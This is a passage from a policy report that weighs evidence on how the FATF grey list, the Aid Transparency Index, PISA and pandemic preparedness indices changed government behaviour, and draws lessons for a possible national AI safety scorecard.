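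The costs fall mostly on poorer countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of it after leaving the list. A bank can quickly close its accounts with a foreign bank, but rebuilding the relationship takes time and money. Of the 18 places now on the grey list, only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are rich.

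Much of this harm comes from banks doing more than FATF asks. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that grey-listing does not require banks to apply extra checks to every customer connected with a country. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, warns in *International cooperation* that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers. But a bank earns little from a small charity that sends money to South Sudan, and it may face a heavy fine if the money reaches the wrong people. Dropping the charity is the safe choice, even if the charity has done nothing wrong.

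FATF has tried to limit this. It asks governments that apply extra checks to Myanmar not to disrupt aid, legitimate charities or the money migrants send home. In June 2026 it added humanitarian exemptions to its recommendation on terrorism sanctions, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026). These steps may help, but banks still decide whether to take the risk, and they have little to gain from taking it.

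### What penalties do to candour

Both systems need information that governments would sometimes prefer to hide, and their effects on openness are mixed. The trafficking report led many governments to start collecting data, and it gives them credit for finding victims. But a government that expects the lowest grade whatever it does has little reason to cooperate. China, which is in Tier 3, has failed to supply complete data for nine years in a row, according to The Tribune's *US State Department report keeps China in Tier 3 over forced labour* (2026). China would probably hide much of this information anyway, so the grade is at most part of the reason.

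FATF relies less on voluntary disclosure because its assessors visit the country and can ask to see cases. But an official who tells them that prosecutors ignore money laundering may help put the country on the grey list. Telling a foreign colleague informally could bring useful advice without that risk. When a penalty depends on the answers, assessors need the power to check them, and governments have less reason to volunteer problems the assessors have missed.

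Penalties can make indifferent governments act, and FATF's action plans show that they can get governments to enforce laws as well as pass them if a country has to demonstrate enforcement before it gets off the list. The trafficking report suggests that much of the pressure doesn't depend on penalties, since countries with no American aid to lose also seem to have responded.

### No equivalent penalty for AI safety

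No AI safety grade carries a comparable penalty for a country. The European Union can fine companies under its AI Act, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to some countries, but neither measure depends on a country's AI safety grade.

A system like FATF's would need companies that, like banks, are hard for a country to do without and face punishment for ignoring the list. Chip makers and cloud providers come closest. A few governments could require them to make extra checks on customers in countries with poor safety controls, much as they now require banks to do for customers from blacklisted countries.

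But the countries that matter most for frontier AI would be the hardest to punish. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, and both could retaliate. The penalty would fall more heavily on countries that import AI and build no frontier models, just as grey-listing mostly hurts countries far from the main financial centres. Errors in the score would also do much more harm. If access to chips had depended on the *Global Index for AI Safety*, for example, Argentina might have kept its access because it had a cybercrime unit, while Peru lost access because it didn't.

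## The Aid Transparency Index

The Aid Transparency Index grades aid agencies on how much they publish about their spending and plans. A low grade carries no penalty, and few voters have heard of the index, so it has to work mainly by influencing the people who run the agencies. Its publisher, Publish What You Fund, is a small British campaign group that has graded agencies since 2011, at first every year and now every two years.

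### What an agency has to publish

The index relies on a common data format from the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), a voluntary scheme begun in 2008. If every donor describes its projects in the same format, a health ministry can add up what they all plan to spend in its country.

For the 2024 edition, researchers spent six months checking 50 agencies against 35 indicators and analysed about 18,500 data points, according to Devex's *The world's donors are more transparent than before, new index shows* (2024). Some indicators cover the whole organisation, such as whether it publishes an annual report, country strategies and budgets for future years. Others cover individual projects, including their budgets, objectives and results. Publish What You Fund's *2026 Aid Transparency Index technical paper* describes a manual survey, automated tests of data quality and a measure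 of how often agencies publish. Twenty-nine independent experts reviewed the 2024 assessments, according to Tilley and Jenkins's *2024 Aid Transparency Index report* (2024).

Each agency gets a score out of 100, a rank and one of five tiers: very poor, poor, fair, good or very good. Each tier covers about 20 points. Publish What You Fund's *2012 Aid Transparency Index* (2012) gave readers an online tool for changing the weights.

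Contact with agencies before publication is a large part of the process. Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process* says that organisations taking full part in the 2026 edition got a practice round with detailed feedback, so an agency could fix missing data before anyone outside saw its grade. Preparing for the assessment in this way largely serves the index's goal, because an agency that adds a missing budget has become more transparent. An agency could still game some indicators by filling a field with a vague sentence about a project's objectives.

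### Before and after inclusion

Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, tested whether agencies became more transparent once the index covered them. They couldn't use the index's own scores, because an agency has no score from before its inclusion. Instead, they built a separate data set on donors' transparency from 2006 to 2013 and compared donors before and after inclusion. The data covered dedicated aid agencies and other public bodies that give aid.

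Some agencies would have published more by 2013 even without the index, because IATI began in 2008 and President Obama told American agencies to be more transparent in 2009. But agencies responded very differently to being included in the index, and Honig and Weaver found that much of the difference depended on how independent an agency was from the rest of government.

Their statistical model lets the effect of inclusion change with independence. Using the coefficients in Honig and Weaver's published correction, the effect is:

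change in transparency = −9.04 + (37.97 × independence)

The table assumes that independence runs from 0 to 1, as such measures usually do.

| Agency's independence | Estimated effect of inclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | −9 points |
| 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +10 points |
| 1 | +29 points |

The estimates for agencies with no independence or complete independence are less reliable than those in between, because few such agencies are likely to exist. Ten points is still a substantial effect for a small charity to have on a government agency. Independence mattered for aid agencies but not for the other bodies. This is harder to explain by a general trend towards openness, which should have affected both groups, although independent aid agencies may also have had their own reasons for joining IATI sooner.

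Honig and Weaver drew on more than 150 interviews, conducted between 2010 and 2017, to find out what happened inside agencies. (Weaver's later summary, Publish What You Fund's *The promise* (2020), puts the number above 400.) They concluded that the index worked mainly by influencing elites directly, through professional norms, organisational learning and peer pressure. That is, officials came to see publishing data as part of doing their job well, learned how to do it, and cared how their agency compared with others. Voters and the media, who mattered so much in India's Doing Business campaign, had a much smaller role.

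This is good evidence that a score can work through professional networks alone, though it probably helped that donors had already agreed on a data standard and many officials accepted that openness was desirable.

### The French agency's "Fair" grade

The Agence Française de Développement (AFD), France's development agency, was unhappy with its "Fair" grade in 2024. Publish What You Fund (2025) then cancelled the next edition of the index because it could not raise $300,000. AFD still backed a relaunch from May 2025 and signed up to be graded again.

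In *The goal is "Good"* (Cavenett, 2026), Catherine Bareyre, AFD's head of accountability, explained why. She said that the index was the only independent rating of its kind and that AFD wanted to make a public commitment. It was also useful for "reputation, recognition of our work, and for building trust". By October 2026, AFD was about to update its transparency policy to include new data on project results, which another department had helped supply through a data portal. Every division, including AFD's subsidiaries, had taken part in the revision, and the chief executive supported it.

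After receiving a disappointing grade, AFD revised its policy and published its results more widely. The grade wasn't the only cause. Transparency was already in AFD's strategic plan, and Bareyre also argued that a shrinking aid budget made accountability more important. She was speaking to the index's publisher, so she had good reason to speak well of the index.

### Peer pressure, a checklist or an argument for reformers

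There are at least three ways the index could have changed what agencies do, and they have different implications for a new scorecard.

If the index works mainly by embarrassing agencies in front of their peers, the ranking is essential and private feedback would achieve little. Honig and Weaver's interviews support some role for peer pressure, and Bareyre mentions reputation. But AFD helped to revive the index after it was cancelled, whereas an agency that only wanted to avoid embarrassment would have welcomed the cancellation.

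The index may instead help by replacing a vague request to be more transparent with specific tasks that a manager can assign, such as publishing next year's budget for each country. The British government uses Publish What You Fund's advice in this way. After the group's 2025 review of British aid, the government published a response to its recommendations, listing the actions that each department had taken or would take. If the improvement comes from the checklist, a publisher could achieve much of it by sending agencies their results privately.

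A third possibility is that some officials already wanted to publish more, and a low grade helped them persuade their superiors. That would explain why Bareyre values recognition of her team's work. It would also explain why independent aid agencies responded most, since their reformers needed permission from fewer people. If so, a grade would do little in an agency where nobody wants reform.

The evidence fits a combination of the last two better than embarrassment alone. Peer pressure probably helps get senior managers' attention, after which the checklist and the people willing to work through it matter more. The 2026 edition could provide a partial test, because Publish What You Fund also graded major government donors that had not signed up for the full process. If donors that received detailed feedback improved more than those that didn't, that would support the checklist explanation,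 though agencies that signed up were probably already keener to improve.

Donors have also shared knowledge with each other, though the effects are hard to measure. The UK government's *UK NAP6 final status update commitment 2* marks a promise to share good practice with other donors as completed because Britain regularly took part in IATI meetings and working groups. Attendance doesn't show that another donor learned anything, but IATI members use the same data format, so an official who asks a better-scoring agency for help can get an answer that applies directly to the same field in their own data.

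### Publishing is easier than changing

An aid agency should already know its budgets, project locations and objectives. Publishing them takes staff and software and can embarrass ministers, but the agency can keep funding the same projects in the same way. Publish What You Fund itself argued in 2012 that donors could make aid more transparent "without great difficulty". Spain's aid agency, AECID, gained 57.7 points between 2024 and 2026, the largest rise in the index's history. A government is unlikely to improve its courts or police that much in two years.

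Published data also has to reach people who can use it. Publish What You Fund says that growing numbers of researchers, journalists, governments and charities rely on aid data, but use is hard to measure and the group has an interest in showing that it is widespread. Coverage is also incomplete. Devex reported in 2024 that only 545 of the 1,672 users registered with IATI had recorded data in the previous year. The World Bank's *Better data first, then AI* argues that governments still need connected data before AI can show them where aid money goes and where the gaps are.

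Even when people can use the information, aid may not improve. *When Does Transparency Improve Performance?* (Honig, Lall and Parks, 2019) studied 23,000 aid projects in 148 countries. It argues that access-to-information policies, which give people a formal right to request information from an agency, improve performance only when something stops officials from evading them. The study didn't test the index, but it gives reason to doubt that disclosure alone improves aid. A high transparency score doesn't show that an agency's aid is effective, since the agency could publish excellent data about a useless project.

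### The 2026 edition

The latest edition came out on 4 November 2026. It rated 20 of the 33 ranked organisations good or very good, and international organisations took the top five places. The African Development Bank came first with 98.8 out of 100 for its lending to governments, the same score as in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Le portefeuille souverain de la Banque africaine de développement, champion mondial* (2026).

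The largest donors did much worse. In *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise*, Forster (2026) reports that Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom, which together gave over 40 per cent of official aid in 2025, all became less transparent.

| Donor body | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (BMZ-GIZ) | 75.2 | 59.7 |
| United Kingdom (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office) | 82.9 | 69.0 |
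| United States (State Department) | 48.6 | 42.6 |

The American loss is larger than the table shows, because the government dismantled USAID, its main aid agency, which had scored about 66 in 2024. The State Department is now the only American agency in the index. Much of the information missing from the three donors concerns future budgets, strategies and objectives, so outsiders can see the donors' past spending more easily than their plans.

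The average score of organisations that appeared in both editions fell only slightly, from 62.7 to 62.1. But Spain's rise alone added almost two points to the average, so the others must have fallen by about two and a half points on average.

Some of this followed upheaval in the agencies. Aid fell by more than a fifth in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to *OECD*, a Deutsche Welle article (Hallam, 2026). Forster replies that a donor whose budget has been cut still knows what it now intends to spend. Reorganisation may matter more than budget cuts. Britain's score also fell by 13.5 points in 2022, after the government merged its aid department into the foreign ministry, according to Publish What You Fund. Both the British and American changes moved aid out of a separate agency, and Honig and Weaver's results suggest that less independent agencies respond less to the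 index. Britain's score recovered by 2024, though, so a merger need not lower a score permanently.

The index's funding is another weakness, because Publish What You Fund relaunched it by charging organisations for accreditation and now takes money from some of those it grades. The World Bank had a similar conflict when it sold advice to governments that it ranked. Under the *Aid Transparency Index 2026 information pack*, paying participants can also choose, one time only, to stay out of the ranking after seeing their final results. This may persuade a nervous agency to take part and learn from the feedback, but if agencies with bad results use the option, the published ranking will make the field look better than it is. Publish What You Fund limited the problem by grading the major government donors from the 2024 edition whether or not they paid.

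### Disclosure in AI safety

Several AI safety practices resemble publishing aid data. An AI safety institute could publish its budget, its staff numbers and, for each model it tests, the version, the date, the methods and the main results. A government could list the AI systems its departments use. Most of this information already exists, publishing it is useful in itself, and outsiders can check whether it has been published. Some scorecards for AI companies already grade this kind of disclosure.

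Other practices depend on what people do before there is anything to publish. Testing a model well requires skilled staff and access to the model, and protecting it from theft requires good security. Stopping a dangerous release may mean a fight with a powerful company. A transparency score can show that an institute published a test report, but only an expert can judge whether the test would have caught a serious fault. Full disclosure can even be harmful, for example if a report explains how to get around a model's safeguards.

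Incident reporting falls in between. A common form would help, as IATI's format does for aid projects. But a government first needs a way to find out about incidents, and an honest report can be far more embarrassing than a project budget.

The staff of AI safety institutes are a small professional community, so they could be the kind of audience that made the aid index work. Honig and Weaver's results suggest that a disclosure score would most affect institutes that can publish without asking a minister, and might not affect the others at all.

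## The OECD's PISA school tests

The OECD calculates scores in its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) from a test that 15-year-olds sit, so a government cannot raise its score just by publishing what it already knows, as an aid agency can with its transparency score. PISA is also the best-known case of countries studying and copying one another after a ranking.

The OECD has used PISA to test pupils in reading, mathematics and science since 2000, usually every three years. No money or sanction depends on the results. Cormann (2026), in *International launch of PISA 2025*, compared the method to an opinion poll. The 760,000 pupils who took the latest test, in 91 countries and economies, represented about 33 million. Most countries test at least 5,000 pupils. Pupils have to apply what they know to practical problems rather than repeat a particular curriculum. The OECD originally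 set the scale so that its members averaged 500 points. It estimates that pupils of the age tested gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, but warns against applying that figure mechanically to gaps between countries.

This makes PISA far more valid than a count of laws, at least for the skills it covers. But it measures results, not policies, so a minister learns how well the country's pupils did without learning why.

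A country's rank is also less precise than it looks. In the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, Germany's 486 points in science put it 23rd, but that score is not statistically different from those of 11 other countries. Germany's true rank could be anywhere from about 20th to 31st. The OECD publishes these overlaps, but the ranking gets most of the public attention.

### Germany after 2001

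Germans had long been proud of their schools, so their country's poor results in the first PISA tests, published in December 2001, came as a shock. Martens and Niemann (2013), in *When Do Numbers Count?*, compared the German reaction with that of the United States, which had done similarly badly. Most Americans ignored PISA until the results of late 2010, the first to include Shanghai, which did far better. The education secretary, Arne Duncan, called them a "wake-up call". The structure of government doesn't explain the difference, because the states run the schools in both countries.

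Martens and Niemann also looked at newspaper coverage in 21 OECD countries and found that the amount of coverage did not match countries' ranks. Germany, Spain, Mexico and Austria had a lot, while Canada, Poland, Britain and the United States had little. They argue that a ranking has an impact only if the result is much worse than the country expected and people see the subject as crucial to something else they care about, such as economic growth. They offer this as a framework and don't claim to have proved what caused the reactions. If they are right, a poor AI safety grade would have the most effect in a country that believed it was good at AI safety and thought its economy or security depended on it. A government that had never claimed to be good at AI safety might not react.

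Germany's states, which guard their control over schools, agreed on common national standards and set up an institution to check whether schools met them. Governments also expanded all-day schooling. Hungary, where conditions were similar, made no major changes in response to PISA.

Germany's average in science rose from 487 points in 2000 to 524 in 2012, then fell to 486 in 2025. By the OECD's rule of thumb, the rise and the fall each equal nearly two years of schooling. The OECD set the current science scale in 2006, so the comparison with 2000 is approximate.

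The reforms may well deserve some credit for the rise. The pupils who sat the 2012 test had spent most of their school years under the new policies, and the standards covered the kinds of skills that PISA tests. But the pupils who sat the 2025 test had spent all their school years under those policies, and they did no better than the pupils of 2000. Perhaps the reforms worked and something else, such as the pandemic or a change in the pupil population, later cancelled the gains, or perhaps the reforms never did much and scores rose for other reasons. Nobody can know how Germany would have scored without the reforms, so nobody can say how much of the 37-point rise they caused, and anyone who credits them with all of it also has to explain the later fall.

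### How far governments followed the results

There is better evidence that PISA influenced policy in general. The OECD's *External Evaluation of the Policy Impact of PISA* (2008) surveyed officials, head teachers, parents, researchers and journalists in 43 countries and economies, and 548 of the 905 people contacted replied. The evaluators also visited Canada, Hong Kong, Norway, Poland and Spain. They found that PISA had affected policy in all five, and countries with low scores introduced more new policies because of it. High scorers mostly used the results to check their own systems.

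Breakspear's *The Policy Impact of PISA* (2012) found from a survey of country practices that PISA results had influenced reform in most participating countries. Many had added PISA-like skills to their national curricula, and many had set targets for their PISA score or rank. These answers deserve some caution, because a government that has spent money and school time on a test has a reason to call it useful, though a target or a rewritten curriculum is easier to verify than a general claim of influence.

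The 2008 evaluation also found that PISA influenced national policy more than local policy, and had relatively little influence in schools and classrooms. So even though PISA scores are based directly on what pupils can do, much of the response changed policy without changing teaching. One reason is that PISA tests only a sample of pupils and reports a national average, so a head teacher can't tell from it what her own school should change.

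Kijima and Lipscy (2023) went further than opinion surveys by following countries over time. They argue that taking part in international school assessments has a meaningful positive effect on education outcomes, and they examined whether that effect came through elites, domestic politics or pressure from abroad. Their method is much better than comparing participants with non-participants in a single year. But it doesn't fully rule out the possibility that a government may join an assessment just when it has decided to take education seriously, in which case some of the improvement would have come anyway.

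### Copying Finland

Other countries most wanted to copy Finland, which did extremely well in the early rounds. Officials and teachers travelled there to see its schools. Dingwall (2014), on the Knowledge Exchange blog, described lower-ranked countries looking at what Finland and Hong Kong did differently, even though the OECD said the results should identify areas for improvement and not rank countries.

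The OECD wants countries to learn from one another. It designed PISA to give governments evidence on which policies produce better results, according to Education Next (2023), an American education journal. Sjøberg, a Norwegian critic of PISA, objects that OECD reports celebrate successful systems and suggest that others copy them.

Governments can't tell from a ranking which features of a top-scoring country caused its success, which makes it hard to know what to copy. Suppose officials visit the ten highest-scoring countries and find that teachers choose their own textbooks in eight of them. If teachers also choose in eight of the ten lowest-scoring countries, the pattern is no evidence that the practice helps, but officials who visit only the top ten won't find that out. Even if the practice were common at the top and rare at the bottom, it might not have caused the high scores, because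 governments might trust teachers more where pupils already do well.

Timing makes this harder. A 15-year-old who took the test in 2000 had been at school since the early 1990s, so Finland's first result reflected a decade of schooling, as well as whatever parents had done at home. Visitors in 2005 saw the schools as they were that year. If Finland had changed an important policy in between, the visitors could have copied a change that would later lower Finland's scores.

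Finland's later results are a useful test of how well anyone understood its success. Its science average fell from 563 points in 2006 to 504 in 2025, when Finland came 12th. Only a small part of this decline is common to rich countries. Finland's average fell by 27 points between 2015 and 2025, while the OECD's fell by 7, according to Schleicher in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*. Hong Kong, the other model that Dingwall mentioned, came 17th in 2025, statistically level with Poland and Türkiye.

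The policies that visitors copied may still have been good despite the decline, since phones, budget cuts or changes in families can lower scores even when a teaching method works well. But if Finland's own officials couldn't keep the scores up, a delegation that spent a week in Helsinki probably hadn't worked out what produced them. Most of the copying was therefore closer to emulation than to learning, even though it began with evidence of success. Governments copying the leaders of an AI safety scorecard would know even less, because serious AI disasters are too rare to measure each country's results.

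### Comparing changes instead of ranks

Researchers can get much more out of PISA than a list of winners. Bergbauer, Hanushek and Woessmann, in *Testing*, used results for over two million pupils in 59 countries, from six rounds between 2000 and 2015, to study different ways of assessing pupils. Their basic approach, in simplified form, is:

score = country effect + year effect + (b × use of external tests) + other factors

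The country effect accounts for anything about a country that stays the same, such as a long tradition of respect for teachers, and the year effect accounts for anything that affects every country in the same round. b is then the change in scores when a country changes its use of external tests, compared with countries that did not change theirs.

Suppose country A introduces a national exam and its score rises from 480 to 492, while country B introduces no exam and its score rises from 500 to 503. The estimated effect of the exam is 12 minus 3, or 9 points. Visitors who relied on a ranking would have gone to B because it still scores higher, but the useful evidence is in A.

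Bergbauer and colleagues found that pupils' results improved when countries expanded standardised tests that allow outside comparison of schools or pupils. The estimated effect of exams can still be misleading if a government introduces them and retrains its teachers at the same time, because the estimate then includes the effect of the retraining.

The evidence from a single round is much weaker. Cambridge Assessment's *Investigating the relationship between aspects of countries' assessment systems and achievement* related countries' assessment systems to their PISA 2009 scores and found very few statistically significant effects. It also found that adjusting the scores could substantially change how countries compared. Its main method moved the United Kingdom well up the ranking, though other methods might not have. A government deciding which country to copy might therefore choose differently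 depending on the adjustment method it used.

### Politicians and the choice of evidence

Because PISA doesn't show which policy caused a score, politicians can cite it in support of almost any policy. The 2008 evaluation found that many countries used their PISA performance to justify reforms, and that these reforms often didn't form a coherent whole. Portugal's government used PISA to justify new arrangements for assessing teachers, though the data did not support them. Finnish ministers used their country's excellent results to promote new policies for gifted pupils.

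According to Tes' *How Pisa came to rule the world*, governments in England used PISA results to justify sweeping and controversial reforms from 2010. Michael Gove, then education secretary, cited a PISA conclusion that schools do better with more independence over spending, as long as they publish their results. He used it to support the expansion of academies, state schools that local councils don't control. Dingwall notes that research by Cambridge Assessment challenged that conclusion.

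*Examining the influence of international large-scale assessments on national education policies*, which combines a literature review with two surveys, concludes that governments appear to use such tests to legitimise reforms. In its surveys of experts, policymakers and educators, 38 per cent of respondents said that countries generally misused the assessments in making policy. Using the tests to legitimise reforms isn't always harmful, since a minister with a good reform may need a bad score to get it through parliament, much as a low transparency grade seems to have helped reformers inside aid agencies. But a bad score can also help a minister pass a bad reform.

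### The case against PISA

In May 2014, dozens of academics published an open letter to Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA at the OECD. They argued that PISA's three-year cycle pushes governments towards quick fixes, although most changes in education take decades to work. They also said PISA draws attention to the few things it can measure and away from others, such as moral, civic and artistic development. They asked the OECD to consider skipping the next round. Schleicher replied that nothing suggested PISA had caused a shift to short-term fixes, and that it had given policymakers and researchers many more opportunities to work together.

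The letter's point about timing seems right. Pupils tested three years after a reform have spent most of their school lives under the old system, so a government that judges the reform by the next score is mostly measuring the effects of earlier policies. Schleicher is right that proof of harm is hard to find, but governments have often used PISA to justify whatever they wanted to do, so the critics have a fair point.

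The claim that PISA narrows teaching looks weaker. The evaluators found little sign that PISA affected classrooms, which limits its benefits but also means it can't narrow teaching much. No teacher's job depends on PISA, and national exams give schools a much stronger reason to teach to the test. The OECD has also broadened the assessment, and the 2025 round covered curiosity, perseverance and the use of AI. PISA could still narrow teaching through national curricula, since many countries have rewritten theirs to include the skills it tests.

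### Who takes the test

A country can also raise its average by changing who sits the test. If 90 per cent of a country's pupils would average 490 points and the other 10 per cent would average 380, the true average is 479. Leaving out the weaker group raises the score by 11 points, about half a year of schooling, even though no pupil has learned more. The OECD limits such exclusions and enforces the limit. Ara's *Free fall in PISA tests* (2026) reports that the OECD left Catalonia out of the 2025 report because the region had excluded more pupils than the rules permit. The region may not have done so deliberately.

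China's first place in science and mathematics comes from Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Mint's *OECD PISA 2025 rankings* (2026) notes that these four regions are relatively prosperous and don't represent the whole country. PISA also covers only young people who are in school, so a poor country that succeeds in keeping struggling teenagers there until 16 may see its average fall.

The age rule also gives governments an incentive to stop making pupils repeat years. PISA selects pupils by age, whatever year of school they are in, so a 15-year-old who has repeated a year has covered less of the curriculum than others of the same age. *Policymaking to the test?* reports that repetition is the policy most strongly associated with low performance in international assessments, and cautions that this should be interpreted in light of how the tests are designed. Ending repetition may be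 sensible for other reasons, but it could raise a country's score even if pupils learned no more in each year of school.

### Falling scores in 2025

The 2025 results, published on 8 September 2026, gave the lowest OECD averages so far in all three subjects. Science was stable compared with 2022, but reading fell by about 14 points and mathematics by 9. Since 2015, reading has fallen by 28 points and mathematics by 22, according to NDTV's *PISA 2025*. The OECD says the pandemic can't explain all of the declines, because some began before it.

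Readers can easily misread even a good measure. The gap between rich and poor pupils narrowed, but in science this happened because advantaged pupils' scores fell by 8 points while disadvantaged pupils' scores stayed the same. A scorecard that awarded points for a smaller gap would have rewarded countries when their better-off pupils did worse.

PISA has measured results directly for 25 years, and most participating governments report that it influenced their reforms, yet pupils in OECD countries do worse on average than when the comparisons began. The evidence that PISA changes what governments do is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps them choose policies that work. Average scores might have fallen further without PISA, and some countries may have gained from what they learned.

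## Pandemic preparedness scores before and after COVID-19

A government's readiness for a rare disaster is much harder to check than pupils' knowledge, which the OECD can test directly, because the disaster may not come for decades. An AI safety scorecard would have this problem. The closest parallel is readiness for epidemics, which two instruments were already scoring when COVID-19 arrived. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index ranked 195 countries in October 2019. The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary review that the World Health Organization (WHO) has offered since 2016.

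### A ranking from public documents

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reports that 110 researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit spent a year collecting and checking answers to 140 questions about each country. That is about one answer per researcher per working day, so haste was probably not the index's main weakness.

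The researchers chose to use only public information, though governments had a chance to check it. The questions fall into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality and infrastructure. No money or sanction depended on the result. NTI's co-chair, Sam Nunn, presented the index as a way for citizens to hold officials accountable.

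The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. The United States came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom came second.

Like the *Global Index for AI Safety*, NTI's pandemic preparedness index had little evidence of what countries did in practice to score. NTI reported that fewer than 5 per cent of countries showed evidence of a requirement to test their emergency operations centres every year.

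### The American president and the number-one rank

On 26 February 2020, President Trump read out the index's top ten at a press conference. The United States had counted 15 COVID-19 cases by then, excluding people brought home from abroad. "We're rated number one for being prepared," he said, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Trump, Vice President Pence* (2020). When a reporter asked whether the virus would inevitably spread, he said the country was "totally prepared" and cited the study again.

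Trump reported the United States' rank correctly, but the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. He would probably have reassured the public without the index, so it is not much to blame for American policy. But it gave him respectable evidence for a claim that its makers rejected.

Two months later, the GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* tried to correct the impression by pointing out that the United States ranked 175th of 195 countries on access to healthcare and scored zero on public confidence in government. The index had recorded these weaknesses, but they weren't visible in the country's overall score.

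The health-system scores from the 2021 edition, in GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021), show how this happens:

| Health-system indicator | United States | World average |
|---|---|---|
| Access to healthcare | 33.5 | 55.2 |
| Sending out medical supplies and staff | 50 | 10.3 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | 70.5 | 30 |
| Supply chains | 72.2 | 28.5 |
| Communication with health workers | 100 | 10.8 |
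| Infection control | 100 | 40.5 |
| Testing and approving new treatments | 100 | 45.1 |
| Category score | 75.2 | 31.5 |

The category score is the plain average of the seven indicators, so three perfect scores more than offset a low score for access to healthcare. Those strengths may not make up for poor access in an epidemic. Even if a country approves a new treatment quickly, people who avoid the doctor because they can't pay may still die.

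### Early comparisons with COVID-19

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested both instruments in the first months of the pandemic, starting with how quickly countries detected their first case. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had detected cases from China. The volume of air travel from affected Chinese cities explained most of the differences in timing, and the preparedness scores explained very little beyond that.

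Countries with higher scores had somewhat more deaths per million people up to 1 July, with a correlation of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a useful readiness score should have a negative correlation with deaths. Once the researchers took other factors into account, neither score predicted deaths, but age did. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths.

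A larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2022), reached a similar conclusion. It covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and estimated how many people in each country caught the virus and what share of those infected died. It adjusted the infection rates for factors such as altitude, season and income, and the death rates among infected people for age, obesity, smoking and air pollution. Neither instrument, nor any of its components, had a meaningful link with either outcome. Burundi and the Dominican Republic, for example, had low preparedness scores but low adjusted rates of infection and death.

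### Adjusting for age and unreported deaths

Comparisons of reported deaths are biased against well-prepared countries in at least two ways. These countries tend to be rich and have many old people, whom the virus was much more likely to kill. They also test more people and record causes of death more reliably, so more of their COVID-19 deaths appear in the statistics.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct both biases for 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number in a normal period. They then calculated:

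mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

Two invented countries with 10 million people each show what this does. Country A is well prepared, and 20 per cent of its people are 65 or over. Country B is poorly prepared, and 4 per cent of its people are that old. Suppose the reference death rate is 15 per 1,000 for people 65 or over and 0.5 per 1,000 for everyone else.

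| Measure | Country A | Country B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 28,000 | 5,000 | A |
| Excess deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | A |
| Expected deaths, given people's ages | 34,000 | 10,800 | |
| Mortality ratio | 0.88 | 1.85 | B |
| Mortality ratio if B really had 9,000 excess deaths | 0.88 | 0.83 | A, slightly |

Country A looks more than five times as bad on reported deaths, but B looks twice as bad after both corrections.

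In the real data, adjusting for age shifted the correlation in the same direction. Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation between the GHS Index and excess deaths of 0.11 before the adjustment, which could easily be chance, and −0.39 after it. When they also controlled for national income, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio that was 0.21 lower, a substantial difference given the average ratio of 1.79.

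*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the effect of adding the two corrections one at a time. Three hundred days after a country's first case, a 10 per cent higher GHS score was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths. After correction for unreported deaths, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and after correction for age as well, with about 10 per cent fewer. Only the last result was close to statistically significant. In the same analysis, the link was somewhat stronger for the Joint External Evaluation.

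A study that stopped in the summer of 2020 was also likely to reach the opposite conclusion from one that ran for another year. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at the United Kingdom and the major countries of the European Union, which differ less in population age and record-keeping than countries worldwide. The correlation between scores and deaths per person was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

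### How far to trust the later result

The last row of the table of invented countries shows the later finding's main weakness. Many poor countries do not record all deaths, so researchers estimate excess deaths with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research institute. When they used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared. In countries with GHS scores below 40, the institute's estimates of excess deaths are generally two to three times the WHO's.

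They argue that the other two models rely too heavily on reported deaths. That is plausible, since a postmortem study in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. But the case for the index then depends on estimates of uncounted deaths in the countries with the worst data.

Another reason for caution is that three of the eight researchers worked for NTI, which co-founded the index. The team also tested 57 measures, so they set a strict significance threshold of p = 0.0009. After adjustment for income, the overall score had a p-value of 0.0015, above that threshold, although the reported confidence interval still excludes zero. Even with a correlation of −0.39, the score accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries.

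Bollyky and colleagues used death estimates from the same institute in their *Lancet* study, so the choice of estimates can't explain why they found no link. One possible reason is that they analyzed infections and deaths among infected people separately. If preparedness reduced each a little, total deaths could fall noticeably without either reduction passing a strict statistical test. They also adjusted for more characteristics of each country and assumed a different mathematical relationship between scores and outcomes.

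The claim that countries with higher preparedness scores had worse COVID-19 outcomes looks wrong, because the pattern arose mostly from those countries having older populations and better records. It remains uncertain whether higher scores went with better outcomes.

### What trust explained

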